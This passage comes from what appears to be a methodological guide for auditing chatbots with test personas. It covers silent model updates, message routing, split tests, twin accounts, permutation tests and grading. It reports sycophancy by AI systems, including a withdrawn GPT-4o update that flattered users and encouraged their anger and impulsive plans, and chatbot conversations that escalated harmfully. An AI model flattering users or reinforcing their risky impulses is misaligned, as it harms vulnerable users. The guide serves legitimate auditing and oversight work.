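OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented silent update, a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company withdrew it less than a week after release because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

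| Date | What users of "GPT-4o" got |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version, except for a small number of users in a split test |
| 24–25 April | Either version, as the release spread |
| 26–27 April | The new version |
| Late on 27 April | The new version with changed instructions |
| 28–29 April | Either version, as OpenAI restored the earlier one |
| From 30 April | The earlier version |

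An auditor who tested Maya on 23 April and Ruth on 26 April would probably have concluded that ChatGPT flatters adults more than children. OpenAI expected the update between those dates to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so she would have had little warning. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

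Ordinary version changes can also have larger effects than many personas do. Wang and colleagues compared GPT 5.3 Instant with GPT 5.4 Instant through the API. The score for avoiding sycophancy rose from 67.6% to 82.0%, but an auditor tracking only the average across nine benchmarks would have missed this, because that average fell by only 1.3 points. These two models have different names, but a provider could make a change this large without renaming the model.

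### Messages answered by another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that routes sensitive conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system works message by message, that each switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked. ChatGPT does not otherwise notify users of the switch, according to The Decoder.

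A conversation with GPT-4o selected in the menu could therefore contain replies from GPT-5. Asking which model is active is a weak check, because the question is a new, unemotional message that the default model may answer even if another model wrote the previous reply. The question also becomes part of the conversation, so the auditor should ask it last.

Routing might explain part of a result from Kirgis and colleagues. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help far more often in the app than through the API, with an average score per reply of 0.81 in the app and 0.02 through the API. One of their research assistants noted that ChatGPT-4o recommended professional help early in an app conversation, then "switched and started to escalate rapidly" after about the seventh turn. This pattern could come from a router that sends individual messages to another model, or from a single model whose behaviour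 drifts as the conversation gets longer.

Routing can also send differently worded messages to different models. Suppose Maya writes "i feel sick every time i think about the exam" and Ruth writes "What causes nausea before an exam?" The router may send only Maya's message to the more careful model. An auditor testing the effect of a birth date should therefore give both personas the same wording.

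### An endpoint that reversed its behaviour in two months

An API endpoint is the address or model name to which a program sends its requests. Kirgis and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest endpoint in early October 2025 and compared the results with SpiralBench's original runs from mid-August, using the 14 opening messages the two sets of tests shared. Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, but by October helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by a margin of the same order of magnitude.

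A date-stamped version of GPT-5 graded the conversations in this comparison. The human graders' October scores also favour the helpful behaviours, but by only about 2.6 to one, so the size of the October advantage depends on the grader.

A change in the model is the most likely cause. The ChatGPT-4o endpoint's scores were roughly the same in both months, and a change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected them too.

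According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest follows the version of GPT-5 currently in ChatGPT, so an auditor should expect the model to change without a change of name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's default model was updated on 3 October to recognise distress better, which the company says reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The timing and direction of this update fit the reversal, but the link is unconfirmed, and "early October" could mean before or after 3 October.

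ChatGPT's menu doesn't offer the dated model versions that protect an API test from this problem, so an auditor who uses the app needs other safeguards.

### Before and after ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media also compared ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teen mode. Its psychiatric advisers had judged that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. In both rounds, the testers sent these prompts from linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

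| The response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Included any of these resources | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If we treat the answers as independent, chance would produce a difference as large as the one in hotline mentions about 3% of the time, and a difference as large as the fall in answers that mentioned any resource about half the time. So there is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT mentioned hotlines less often, but not that it left more teenagers without any resource.

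The overall hotline figure also combines larger changes in opposite directions. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

The comparison supports the claim that 13-year-olds' accounts received fewer hotline numbers in the second period than in the first, which may be all a parent needs to know. But the institute opens its assessment by asking what the new tools and settings changed for a teenager. It acknowledges that the two rounds were sequential, so the comparison can't show that the teen mode caused the drop.

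The other evidence about the cause is mixed. Responses became about half as long, and follow-up questions almost disappeared from the crisis answers. A new model or new instructions could explain such broad changes. But when the testers repeated 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up, most answers were functionally identical and several were nearly word for word the same. This makes a completely new model less likely, though it doesn't rule out a smaller update.

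### Sending matched requests

The simplest defence against an update is to submit questions in all sessions at the same time, as search auditors already did. Wang and colleagues wrote software that held back each question until every session had its model selected, a new chat open and the text ready, then submitted all the requests within seconds. An auditor can do much the same with two browser windows.

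1. She opens a new chat in Maya's account and one in Ruth's, and checks that both show the same model.
2. She enters the question in both without sending it.
3. She sends one and then immediately the other, alternating which persona goes first.
4. If either request fails or reaches a usage limit, she discards both answers and repeats the pair later.

The last step matters because a replacement answer collected two days later would no longer match its partner.

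Matched requests don't help much while a release is still rolling out. The April update took up to two days to reach everyone, and its withdrawal took about another day, so Maya and Ruth could have asked a question at the same second and got answers from different versions. The auditor should therefore spread her matched pairs over several days so that one bad day can't determine the result.

### Interleaving the personas

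Long conversations are hard to run in parallel, especially when one person types for both personas. The auditor can instead interleave the personas by running one of Maya's conversations, then two of Ruth's, then another of Maya's, and so on.

Suppose the chatbot gives both personas unsafe advice on 20% of the questions until an update on Wednesday evening, and on 40% after that. If the auditor tests Maya from Monday to Wednesday and Ruth from Thursday to Saturday, she finds 20% for Maya and 40% for Ruth, a 20-point gap that has nothing to do with age. If she alternates between the personas all week, both get about 30%, and the false gap disappears even if she never learns of the update.

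The 30% is still a poor estimate, because neither version gives unsafe advice 30% of the time. Interleaving also averages over any change in the persona's effect. If the gap between Maya and Ruth was zero in the old version and is 20 points in the new one, the auditor would find a gap of about 10 points, which neither version has. To avoid reporting such an average, she needs to know when the chatbot changed.

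### Repeating check questions every day

The auditor asks the same set of check questions every day of the audit to detect changes in the chatbot. Twenty questions with five answers each would give her 100 answers a day.

An auditor should choose questions that get unsafe answers only some of the time. Questions that always or never get them can hide a small change in the chatbot, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's API results suggest that most of its prompts had this problem. The auditor should also record features such as the answer's length and whether it contains a hotline number or a follow-up question. In Common Sense Media's two rounds of testing, length and follow-up questions would have revealed a change much sooner than the share of answers that included any resource.

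The auditor should ask the check questions from separate accounts so that they don't add to Maya's and Ruth's histories. She should use at least one account registered to a teenager and one to an adult, since a provider can change the instructions or filters for only one age group. Where the product allows it, she should use temporary chats without personalisation.

The auditor can also send the questions to a dated API model, which should stay the same. If its scores move too, the cause may be her grading. A language model that grades the answers can also change, so she should use a dated version of the grader and regrade some of the first day's answers at the end.

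Wang and colleagues also tested whether the hour or the day of the week helped explain which of about 50,000 answers were correct, and found almost no association. This suggests that busy periods had little effect on accuracy, but the test could not have detected an update halfway through the study, because it grouped a Tuesday in March with a Tuesday in May.

### Testing whether the chatbot has changed

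Answers to the check prompts vary from day to day even if nothing has changed, so the auditor needs a statistical test. If unsafe answers rise from 30 out of 100 to 45 out of 100, a standard two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

That test treats all 100 answers as unrelated, although they come from only 20 questions. A permutation test can take the questions into account:

1. The auditor calculates the difference between the two days, for example in the share of unsafe answers or in average length.
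2. For each question, she pools the ten answers and randomly assigns five to each day.
3. She recalculates the difference between the shuffled days.
4. She repeats the shuffling 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one.

If the chatbot hasn't changed, the dates on the answers are interchangeable, so the difference between the real dates should be similar to the differences found after shuffling them. The same procedure works for an API endpoint. *Model Equality Testing* by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), which Kirgis and colleagues cite, is about testing which model an API serves.

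Testing an unchanged chatbot daily for 30 days at a 5% threshold gives about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent (1 − 0.95³⁰). Dividing the threshold by the number of tests (to about 0.0017) brings that chance back to about 5%. But with 100 answers a day, only a jump of roughly 22 percentage points or more would then raise an alarm.

Smaller changes take more answers to detect. With 700 answers on each side, a week's worth, the auditor would detect a rise from 30% to 35% only about half the time at the 5% significance threshold. Finding no significant change in the check questions therefore doesn't prove that nothing changed, and she should still interleave her personas.

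If the test finds a change, she should estimate its date and analyse the answers from before and after it separately. Comparing Maya with Ruth within each period keeps the version the same. If one period has too few answers to be useful, she can extend the audit.

### An adult account measured in both periods

An auditor who wants to measure the effect of a launch, as Common Sense Media did, has to compare two dates. A comparison account that doesn't get the new feature can help separate the effect of the launch from other changes. For the teen mode, this would be an account registered to an adult, with the same plan and settings, that receives the same prompts in both periods.

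Suppose the shares of answers naming a hotline are as follows.

| Account | July | September | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-year-old's | 40% | 28% | −12 |
| Adult's | 42% | 35% | −7 |

The adult's account never had the teen mode, so something else caused its 7-point fall, perhaps a model update. If the same thing also took 7 points off the 13-year-old's account, the teen mode explains the other 5:

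*(28% − 40%) − (35% − 42%) = −5 points*

This method is called difference-in-differences. An auditor who looked only at the 13-year-old's account would have blamed the teen mode for all 12 points.

The calculation assumes that without the teen mode, both accounts would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. This assumption fails if a model update affects teenagers' accounts more than adults', which is quite possible when a provider trains its models to follow special rules for users under 18. It also fails if the provider improves its crisis answers for adults at the same time.

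The auditor can't test the assumption directly, but if she also has results from May and June, she can check whether it held before the launch. If both accounts' results rose and fell together in those months, the assumption becomes more plausible. If they had already begun to diverge, she shouldn't attribute the later difference to the teen mode.

The prompts can also spoil the comparison by causing OpenAI's age prediction to move the adult's account into the teen version, so the auditor should check the account's age category before and after each round.

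The result is less precise than a simple before-and-after difference because it combines four measured rates. If the auditor sends 201 prompts once from each account in each period, the standard error of the −5-point result is up to about 7 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. Sending every prompt seven times would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points.

The institute could not have made this calculation from its published results, because it reports adult accounts only from after the launch. It could hardly have planned for the launch, which OpenAI had not yet announced. An auditor of teenagers' accounts can prepare for such a launch by always including a few adult accounts.

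### When only some accounts get a new version

Suppose a provider runs a split test that gives a new version to 10% of accounts at random. The chance that at least one of five test accounts gets it is

*1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%*

If a split test divides accounts 90/10 between two versions, and the auditor uses only one account for Maya and one for Ruth, there is an 18% chance that they get different versions (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). When they do, if the new version gives unsafe advice 20 percentage points more often, the auditor would find a 20-point gap between the personas even if age made no difference.

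Using more accounts makes it more likely that at least one gets the new version, but that account then has less effect on the average.

| Accounts per persona | Chance that at least one gets the new version | Change in the persona's average if exactly one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20 points |
| 5 | 41% | 4 points |
| 10 | 65% | 2 points |
| 20 | 88% | 1 point |

Using several accounts per persona evens out version differences only if the provider assigns versions at random. If it tests a new filter only on adults or only on paid plans, the version differs along with the persona, and extra accounts won't remove the difference. If the provider assigns versions by session, the auditor may get both versions from one account, so she should also spread each account's questions over several sessions.

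An auditor can look for a split test by putting the same check questions to several identically set-up accounts on the same day. If one account's answers consistently differ from the others', it may have a different version of the chatbot. This may have happened with one of the three ChatGPT accounts that Wang and colleagues compared.

The auditor shouldn't drop an account just because its answers to the test questions look odd, since that would let her expectations shape the result. If its answers to the check questions differ from the other accounts' answers, she can report the comparison with and without it. If she is claiming how often a behavior occurs, she should keep the account, because some real users also get the new version.

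Split tests are occasionally visible to the user. In a conversation where a Common Sense Media tester described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, ChatGPT displayed a message saying that the user was "giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT" and asking which of two responses they preferred. An account that gets no such message may still be in a test, because OpenAI also judges new versions by how people use them, which doesn't require asking the user anything.

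An auditor who gets this message should save both responses and mark the conversation in her records. Her choice may affect the rest of the conversation, so she should set a rule before the audit, such as always choosing the first response, and apply it to every persona.

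## Telling a persona's effect from noise: twin accounts, repeats and sample size

Interleaving the personas and using several accounts for each makes it less likely that an auditor will mistake the effect of an update or a split test for a persona's effect. Some noise always remains, so if Maya gets unsafe advice more often than Ruth, the auditor still has to work out whether the gap is larger than noise alone would produce.

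### What makes up a score

Suppose the auditor scores each answer 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not. She can treat the score as a sum:

*score = overall average + persona + account + prompt + time + sampling*

| Term | What it covers | How the auditor deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Whatever Maya's accounts share and Ruth's lack | This is the effect she wants to measure |
| Account | Quirks of one account, such as its split-test version or a stray memory | Several accounts per persona |
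| Prompt | Some questions get unsafe answers more often than others | The same questions for both personas |
| Time | Updates and other changes from day to day | Matched or interleaved conversations |
| Sampling | The model's random choice of words, and the grader's inconsistency | More answers |

If 25% of answers are unsafe on average, Maya's persona might add 5 percentage points, a quirk of her second account might subtract 8, a question about diet pills might add 30, and a recent update might add 10. The answer then has a 62% chance of being unsafe, and random sampling determines whether it scores 1 or 0.

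The sum leaves out interactions, in which one term depends on another. A birth date might change only the answers about alcohol, so the auditor should also compare the personas question by question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variation in language models' scores in a similar way, into items, prompt wordings, repeated runs and the interactions between them. Collecting more data shrinks these parts but not the effect of fixed choices, such as the model or the scoring method, which a researcher can measure only by trying alternatives.

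### Why more questions can't replace more accounts

With one account per persona, the gap between Maya's average and Ruth's is

*(difference between personas) + (difference between accounts) + sampling noise*

Asking more questions reduces sampling noise but not the difference between accounts. If a split test has given Ruth's account a stricter filter, the filter will affect her answers to 2,000 questions as much as her answers to 20.

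Extra questions can even make the mistake more convincing. A test that treats the 2,000 answers as independent would give a tiny p-value and correctly show that the two accounts differ, but it wouldn't show whether a second account for Maya would have differed from her first by just as much.

### The twin-account estimate

Twin accounts, which Hannák and colleagues used as controls in their search audit, provide the missing comparison. Each of their experiments had only one pair of twins, which is a thin basis for a noise floor when answers vary as much as a chatbot's do. An auditor with several accounts per persona can average over many pairs:

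*twin-account estimate = average difference between a Maya account and a Ruth account − average difference between two accounts of the same persona*

Suppose she has four accounts for each persona, asks each one 40 questions, and counts the unsafe answers.

| | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 | Account 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 9 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| Ruth | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 9 |

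Maya's accounts got unsafe advice on 32.5% of the questions and Ruth's on 22.5%, a gap of 10 points. Maya's first account differs from Ruth's four by 3, 1, 1 and 3 answers. The average difference is 4.5 answers across all 16 pairings of a Maya account with a Ruth account, and 3.8 across the 12 pairs of twins, which share a persona (six pairs for each).

The twin-account estimate is therefore about 0.7 answers out of 40, or less than 2 percentage points. Two accounts with different personas differ only slightly more than two accounts with the same persona. The 10-point gap is still the best estimate of how much more unsafe advice Maya gets, but the twin comparison shows that it is uncertain.

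The estimate does not depend on the direction of each difference, so it also works for measures that have no direction, such as the Jaccard index of the products recommended to two accounts. When the scores have a direction, the auditor should also report the ordinary gap.

### Reshuffling whole accounts

The auditor can check the gap with a permutation test, like the one for detecting updates, but here she has to shuffle whole accounts instead of single answers because an account's peculiarities affect all its answers.

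1. She calculates the gap between the two personas' averages, which is 4 answers in the example.
2. She reassigns the names Maya and Ruth among the eight accounts, keeping each account's 40 answers together, and recalculates the gap.
3. She repeats this for all 70 ways of dividing eight accounts into two groups of four.
4. The two-sided p-value is the share of divisions with a gap of at least 4 answers in either direction.

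In the example, 10 of the 70 divisions qualify, so p = 0.14. If she had ignored which account each answer came from and compared 52 unsafe answers out of 160 with 36 out of 160, a standard two-proportion test would have given p = 0.045, and she might have reported a significant effect of age.

The number of accounts limits how small the p-value can be, because the real division always counts toward it, and so does the division that swaps the Maya and Ruth labels on every account.

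| Accounts per persona | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three accounts per persona, the p-value can't fall below 0.10 even if every Maya account does worse than every Ruth account. With one or two, the test can't provide useful evidence of a persona effect, however many questions the auditor asks. The auditor can still use such an audit to support an existence claim and to describe how those accounts differed, but can't attribute the difference to the persona without outside information about how much twin accounts vary.

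If the auditor has matched each Maya account with a Ruth account that gets the questions on the same days and in the same order, she should swap the names only within pairs. With four pairs, there are 16 possible arrangements and the smallest possible p-value is 0.125. She needs six pairs to reach 0.03.

The test also assumes that any account could have been assigned to either persona. The auditor can make this true by randomly assigning email addresses, devices and sign-up slots to the personas. If she opens all of Maya's accounts on Monday and all of Ruth's on Tuesday, reshuffling the persona labels can't show whether the persona or the sign-up day caused the gap.

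In an audit with many personas, the highest and lowest scores can also be far apart by chance. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 language models served simulated users who had different personalities but the same tasks. Its finance part was built from questions on which the user made a large difference. On a typical question, the best-served and worst-served users were 24 points apart with one model and 22 with another, while repeated runs with the same user differed by about 5.

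Those figures make the personas' effect look larger than it is. The finished test has 12 kinds of user per question. If the selection rounds also had 12 and the kind of user made no difference, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 14 points, almost three times the gap between two repeated runs. The observed gaps are still larger than that, and Deng and colleagues kept only questions on which the difference recurred in later rounds and passed a permutation test. Auditors with many personas should likewise compare their largest gap with the largest gap in each reshuffle, or name the two personas they will compare before they start.

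### How much an account's answers are worth

Answers from one account resemble one another because they share its quirks, so 40 answers from one account tell the auditor less than one answer from each of 40 accounts. The design effect measures the loss. For *m* answers per account, it is

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between two answers from the same account. It equals the account's share of the total variation when the persona, questions and dates are the same. With 10 accounts, 40 answers from each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. The 400 answers carry as much information as 400/4.9, or about 82, independent ones.

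| How the auditor collects 400 answers | Design effect at ρ = 0.1 | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 accounts, 200 answers each | 20.9 | 19 |
| 10 accounts, 40 answers each | 4.9 | 82 |
| 20 accounts, 20 answers each | 2.9 | 138 |
| 40 accounts, 10 answers each | 1.9 | 211 |

If answers from the same account have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, they give no more information than 10 independent answers (1/ρ), however many the auditor collects.

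Repeating a question has a similar limit. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs on a coding benchmark. If those are correlations between runs of the same problem, five runs give only as much information about a model's overall score as single runs of 1.0 to 1.5 different problems. Advice probably varies more between runs than pass-or-fail coding results do, but an auditor who wants to generalise beyond her list of questions should usually add questions before adding repeats.

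### Estimating ρ in a pilot

To estimate ρ, the auditor needs several twins of one persona. If the main audit will use seeded accounts, she should seed each twin separately, because the twins' histories may diverge. Suppose six twins answer 40 questions each and give 4, 7, 8, 15, 19 and 19 unsafe answers, which is 30% of all answers.

1. If all the answers were independent, the variance between the counts would be about 40 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 8.4.
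2. The actual variance is 42.4, about five times as large. This ratio estimates the design effect.
3. Rearranging the formula gives ρ = (5.0 − 1)/39, or about 0.10.

This shortcut underestimates ρ if some questions get unsafe answers far more often than others, because part of the 8.4 then comes from differences between questions that all six accounts share. A crossed random-effects model avoids this by estimating separate variances for accounts and questions. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) fits one to the scores seven language models gave the same calls, and an auditor can substitute accounts for the language models and questions for the calls.

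Six twins also give only a rough estimate of ρ. A 95% interval from this pilot runs from about 0.02 to 0.75, so the auditor should check whether her plan would still work if ρ were twice her estimate.

Wang and colleagues' check on ChatGPT accounts can serve as a second pilot. Each of the three accounts gave about 600 answers, and accuracy across accounts had a standard deviation of 1.83 points, compared with about 1.06 if the answers had been independent. The variance is therefore about three times as large, which makes ρ about 0.003. The Claude and Gemini accounts varied less than independent answers would, so their estimated ρ is zero. But all these accounts had memory turned off and answered multiple-choice questions. Accounts that have their own histories and give free-form advice will probably differ more.

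The number of accounts an audit needs depends largely on ρ. Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap at the 5% level, with 40 questions per account and unsafe answers about 30% of the time. If ρ is 0.1, the audit needs about 40 accounts per persona, and doubling the number of questions reduces this only to about 37. If ρ is 0.003, about 10 accounts per persona are enough. At ρ = 0.1, a design with four accounts per group and 20 answers per account, like the earlier one with three kinds of history, would estimate the gap between groups with a standard error of about 12 points, so it could reliably detect only very large effects.

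A pilot can also help an auditor who has only one account per persona. The six twins' rates had a standard deviation of about 16 points. If Maya's and Ruth's accounts vary as much, the gap between them would have to exceed about 59 points to be significant at the 5% level.

### Scoring free text

To hide the persona from the graders, the auditor should remove names, dates and account labels, mix the two personas' answers together, and have the same graders score both. The answers themselves will still contain clues, and she can check how revealing these are by asking the graders to guess the persona after scoring each answer. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, she should have them rescore a sample with the clues edited out.

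Two graders should independently score at least a sample of the answers. Their percentage agreement can be misleading when unsafe answers are rare. If each grader marks 10% of the answers as unsafe, they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, and an actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Grading errors that affect both personas equally make a real gap look smaller. If a grader catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 7.

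Language-model graders need the same checks as human graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses methods from exam marking to test models that grade essays. It examines how strict each model is, whether its scores change between versions, and whether it shows a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the scores for separate qualities. In a chatbot audit, a grader with a halo effect might rate a dangerous dose as less harmful because the answer sounds caring. Reacting to the style of particular answers can change the gap between two personas' average scores, whereas being equally strict with every answer shifts both averages by the same amount and leaves the gap unchanged.

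The auditor can use a pilot to decide how best to spend her money. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimates how much essay scores vary with the writer, the task and the grader, and uses the results to predict the reliability of other designs. If most of the noise in a chatbot audit comes from the accounts, adding another grader will do little to reduce it.

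She should also check answers of every grade. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,280 automatically processed answers, they agreed with the software on 98.7%. But for eight of the nine benchmarks, they reviewed only answers it had marked wrong or failed to read, so they could have missed answers it wrongly marked right. If she rechecked only the answers graded unsafe in a persona audit, she would miss any harmful advice that had been graded safe.

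### When one persona talks for longer

If a language model plays Maya and Ruth, their conversations can differ in length, and a longer conversation gives the assistant more chances to say something the audit counts. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of being unsafe, whoever the user is. A two-reply conversation then contains unsafe advice about 10% of the time, and a four-reply conversation about 19% of the time. If Maya asks more follow-up questions and gets four replies while Ruth gets two, the auditor would find a 9-point gap even though the assistant treats them identically.

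The finance part of PersonaChatBench shows this happening. It has 97 questions with scoring criteria written by experts. For each question, Deng and colleagues used a neutral client and 11 clients with personas, such as a careful learner and a confident contrarian. All 12 began with the same question and the same first reply from the assistant, then either continued or left. Conversations ended after at most eight replies. In the main analysis of 18 models, GPT-6 Luna played every client and graded the results.

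The clients with personas got scores about 2 points higher than the neutral client. But the neutral client left after the first reply in 60% of conversations, compared with 7% for the others, and many criteria gave credit if any reply covered a point. The researchers split the average gain by scoring rule and found that longer conversations explained most of it.

| Scoring rule | Contribution to the gain in points |
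|---|---|
| Credit if any reply covers the point | +2.0 |
| Credit only for the assistant's final position | +0.2 |
| Penalty if any reply contains a harmful or misleading statement | −0.3 |
| Total | +1.9 |

The shared first reply also let the researchers measure the grader's inconsistency. Under the first rule, later replies can't undo the credit for a point that the first reply covered. GPT-6 Luna nevertheless withdrew such credit in 4.4% to 6.0% of cases, which gives a noise floor for the grading. The two personas that challenged the assistant's answers exceeded that floor, losing 14.9% of the credit for its final position, compared with 5.9% for the other four personas that the researchers used on every question. Length alone can't easily explain this effect, because more replies would normally add credit.

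An auditor can avoid the length problem by giving both personas the same number of messages, or by scoring only one reply that every conversation contains, such as the second. If she lets the conversations end naturally, she should report their lengths and give results both per reply and per conversation. The per-reply rate better reflects how the assistant treats each persona, although later replies may be riskier than early ones. The per-conversation rate describes what each persona receives in total. It is the right measure for a rate claim if real teenagers do talk for longer, but a simulated Maya's persistence is not evidence that they do.

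### The record of each run

Other researchers can check the noise calculations only if the auditor keeps a record of every conversation, including those that failed.

| Part of the record | What to save |
|---|---|
| Account | Code number, persona version, sign-up date, plan, age category, settings, and memory contents before the conversation |
| Connection | Access route, model name on the screen, app version, languages, network location, time zone |
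| Conversation | Exact messages, position in the question order, start and end times, the full page, and why it ended |
| Failures | Time-outs, retries, usage limits, closed accounts, and every discarded answer with the reason |
| Scoring | Each grader's score before any discussion, the version of the instructions, and the model version if software did the grading |

Wang and colleagues saved the complete web page for every answer and extracted the text later, so they could fix extraction errors without asking the question again. They logged time-outs and retries, and counted each refusal as an answer. Retrying refusals would have biased the results towards unsafe answers.

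Deng and colleagues give each persona description a new version number whenever they change it, and they record whether each conversation ended naturally, reached its limit or failed. They leave a missing grade blank instead of counting it as zero. In the finance test, 196 of one model's conversations had no valid grade, so its average depends on which conversations received valid grades. An auditor with missing grades should report them separately for each persona.

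Before the first test question, the auditor should write down and date her main outcome, number of accounts, rules for discarding answers and choice of statistical test. Afterwards, she can publish a table that lists each answer's account code number, persona, question, time and score. Transcripts with instructions for self-harm or drug use may need restricted access, but readers can rerun the permutation test from the table alone.

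## Checking test accounts against real users

Statistical tests can show that Maya's accounts get different answers from Ruth's, but both personas are invented. No matter how many twin accounts the auditor opens, she can't tell whether a real 13-year-old gets the same answers as Maya. To find out, she needs a field evaluation with real users' own accounts, or at least some of their histories.

### The test with 800 users

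Wang, Ho and Koyejo used figures for Tesla and Patagonia to show how far API answers can be from users' answers. They recruited their 800 participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The participants earned $12 an hour and were split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

Each participant asked 13 questions, starting a new chat for each, and copied the answers into a survey. People in a pilot had given up on longer lists. Nine questions asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or credit cards. Two came from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of basic moral judgement.

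The researchers sent the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both plain API requests and requests with one of three kinds of text added to imitate real users.

| Simulated user | Added text |
|---|---|
| History | A random conversation from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs |
| Retrieval | A WildChat conversation on a subject close to the question |
| Profile | A short invented description of the user |

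For each recommendation question, the researchers took 100 answers from each group and measured their variety in three ways: the number of different options, how often the five most common options appeared, and entropy, which is higher when recommendations are spread more evenly over more options. Answers to real users were more varied than the API's on all nine questions and all three measures. Answers to history and retrieval users varied less than answers to real users, while answers to profile users tended to vary more than those to real users.

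Results on the knowledge questions were similar. On one question, real users received all four possible answers. Only the profile users received a similar range of answers, and they got the right answer more often. The researchers had picked questions on which the API's answers already varied, so these results don't show how often personal accounts get wrong answers in general.

In a larger API test, ten simulated users of each kind answered 514 MMLU questions. With GPT-4o mini, on 23% of the questions, at least one history user got an answer that had not appeared in ten plain API runs. That figure should be compared with the rate from another ten plain runs, which would also have produced some new answers. An answer that turns up in one run out of ten on average has a 23% chance of being absent from the first ten runs and appearing in the next ten. The Gemini result is harder to attribute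 to chance, because every simulated user scored lower overall than every plain API run.

### Similar variety, different answers

The profile users came closest to real users in how varied the answers they received were, but two groups can receive equally varied answers that have little in common. Suppose a chatbot recommends one company to each person, with the recommendations distributed as follows.

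| Company | Real users | Simulated group A | Simulated group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 40% | 10% | 45% |
| Patagonia | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Nike | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Costco | 10% | 40% | 10% |

Group A has the same variety as the real users, because the same four percentages appear in a different order. But an auditor who relied on group A would report that the chatbot favours Costco. To compare the answers, she can take the difference between the group's percentage and the real users' percentage for each company, add up these differences ignoring their signs, and halve the total. For group A this gives (30 + 10 + 10 + 30)/2 = 40 points, which means that 40% of its recommendations would have to change to match the real users'. For group B it gives 5 points, so group B matches the real users much more closely, even though its variety is not identical.

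Wang, Ho and Koyejo likewise call profiles promising only if researchers can align the distribution of answers with that of real users. Their own profiles were not designed to do this. Each combined a random description, such as a mayor working on public health in a village, with five random personal details, such as being retired or having eight grandchildren.

An auditor has to compare test accounts with real users separately for each persona, because the overall rates can match even when the rates for each persona don't. Suppose half of a chatbot's real users are teenagers, and it warns all of them about caffeine pills but none of the adults. If half the teenage test accounts and half the adult ones got the warning, they would match the overall rate but miss the effect of age.

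### What the 58-point gap contains

Personalisation may explain only part of the gap between Tesla's 93% through the API and its 35% in real accounts, because the two settings also differed in other ways. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, describes in more detail what appear to be the same 800 accounts, which participants used in April and May 2025.

| Difference from the API | Reason to think it could matter |
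|---|---|
| The app's instructions and tools | The Stanford comparison found gaps between the app and the API even with memory off |
| Location | Apart from answers that named only chains, 59% of ChatGPT's restaurant answers and 81% of Gemini's were local to the user |
| Date | The API calls and the participants' answers may come from different days |
| The survey | It told ChatGPT users to switch memory on, and invited them to fill in custom instructions if they wanted to use them |
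| Earlier questions | Memory was on throughout, and 4 of 32 chats that the researchers could check contained earlier conversation |

The dating-app answers suggest that some of the variety had little to do with who the users were. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app mainly for queer men, to 60 participants, only two of whom identified as queer men. Through the API, the same model never recommended an app for queer users. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues take this contrast as a sign of at least minimal personalisation, but a general difference between the ChatGPT app and the API would explain it at least as well. ChatGPT recommended a queer-oriented app to 14 of the 77 queer participants (18%) and Grindr alone to about 15% of all participants. If it had been using information about the participants, the gap between those figures should have been much larger.

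To isolate the effect of memory, the study also needed to have the same users ask the same questions with memory off. Suppose the results had been as follows.

| Condition | Tesla recommended |
|---|---|
| API | 93% |
| Users' own accounts, memory off | 60% |
| Users' own accounts, memory on | 35% |

Memory would then account for 25 of the 58 percentage points, and the app, location, date and other account details would account for the remaining 33. If the rate with memory off had also been 35%, memory would have made no difference to how often ChatGPT recommended Tesla.

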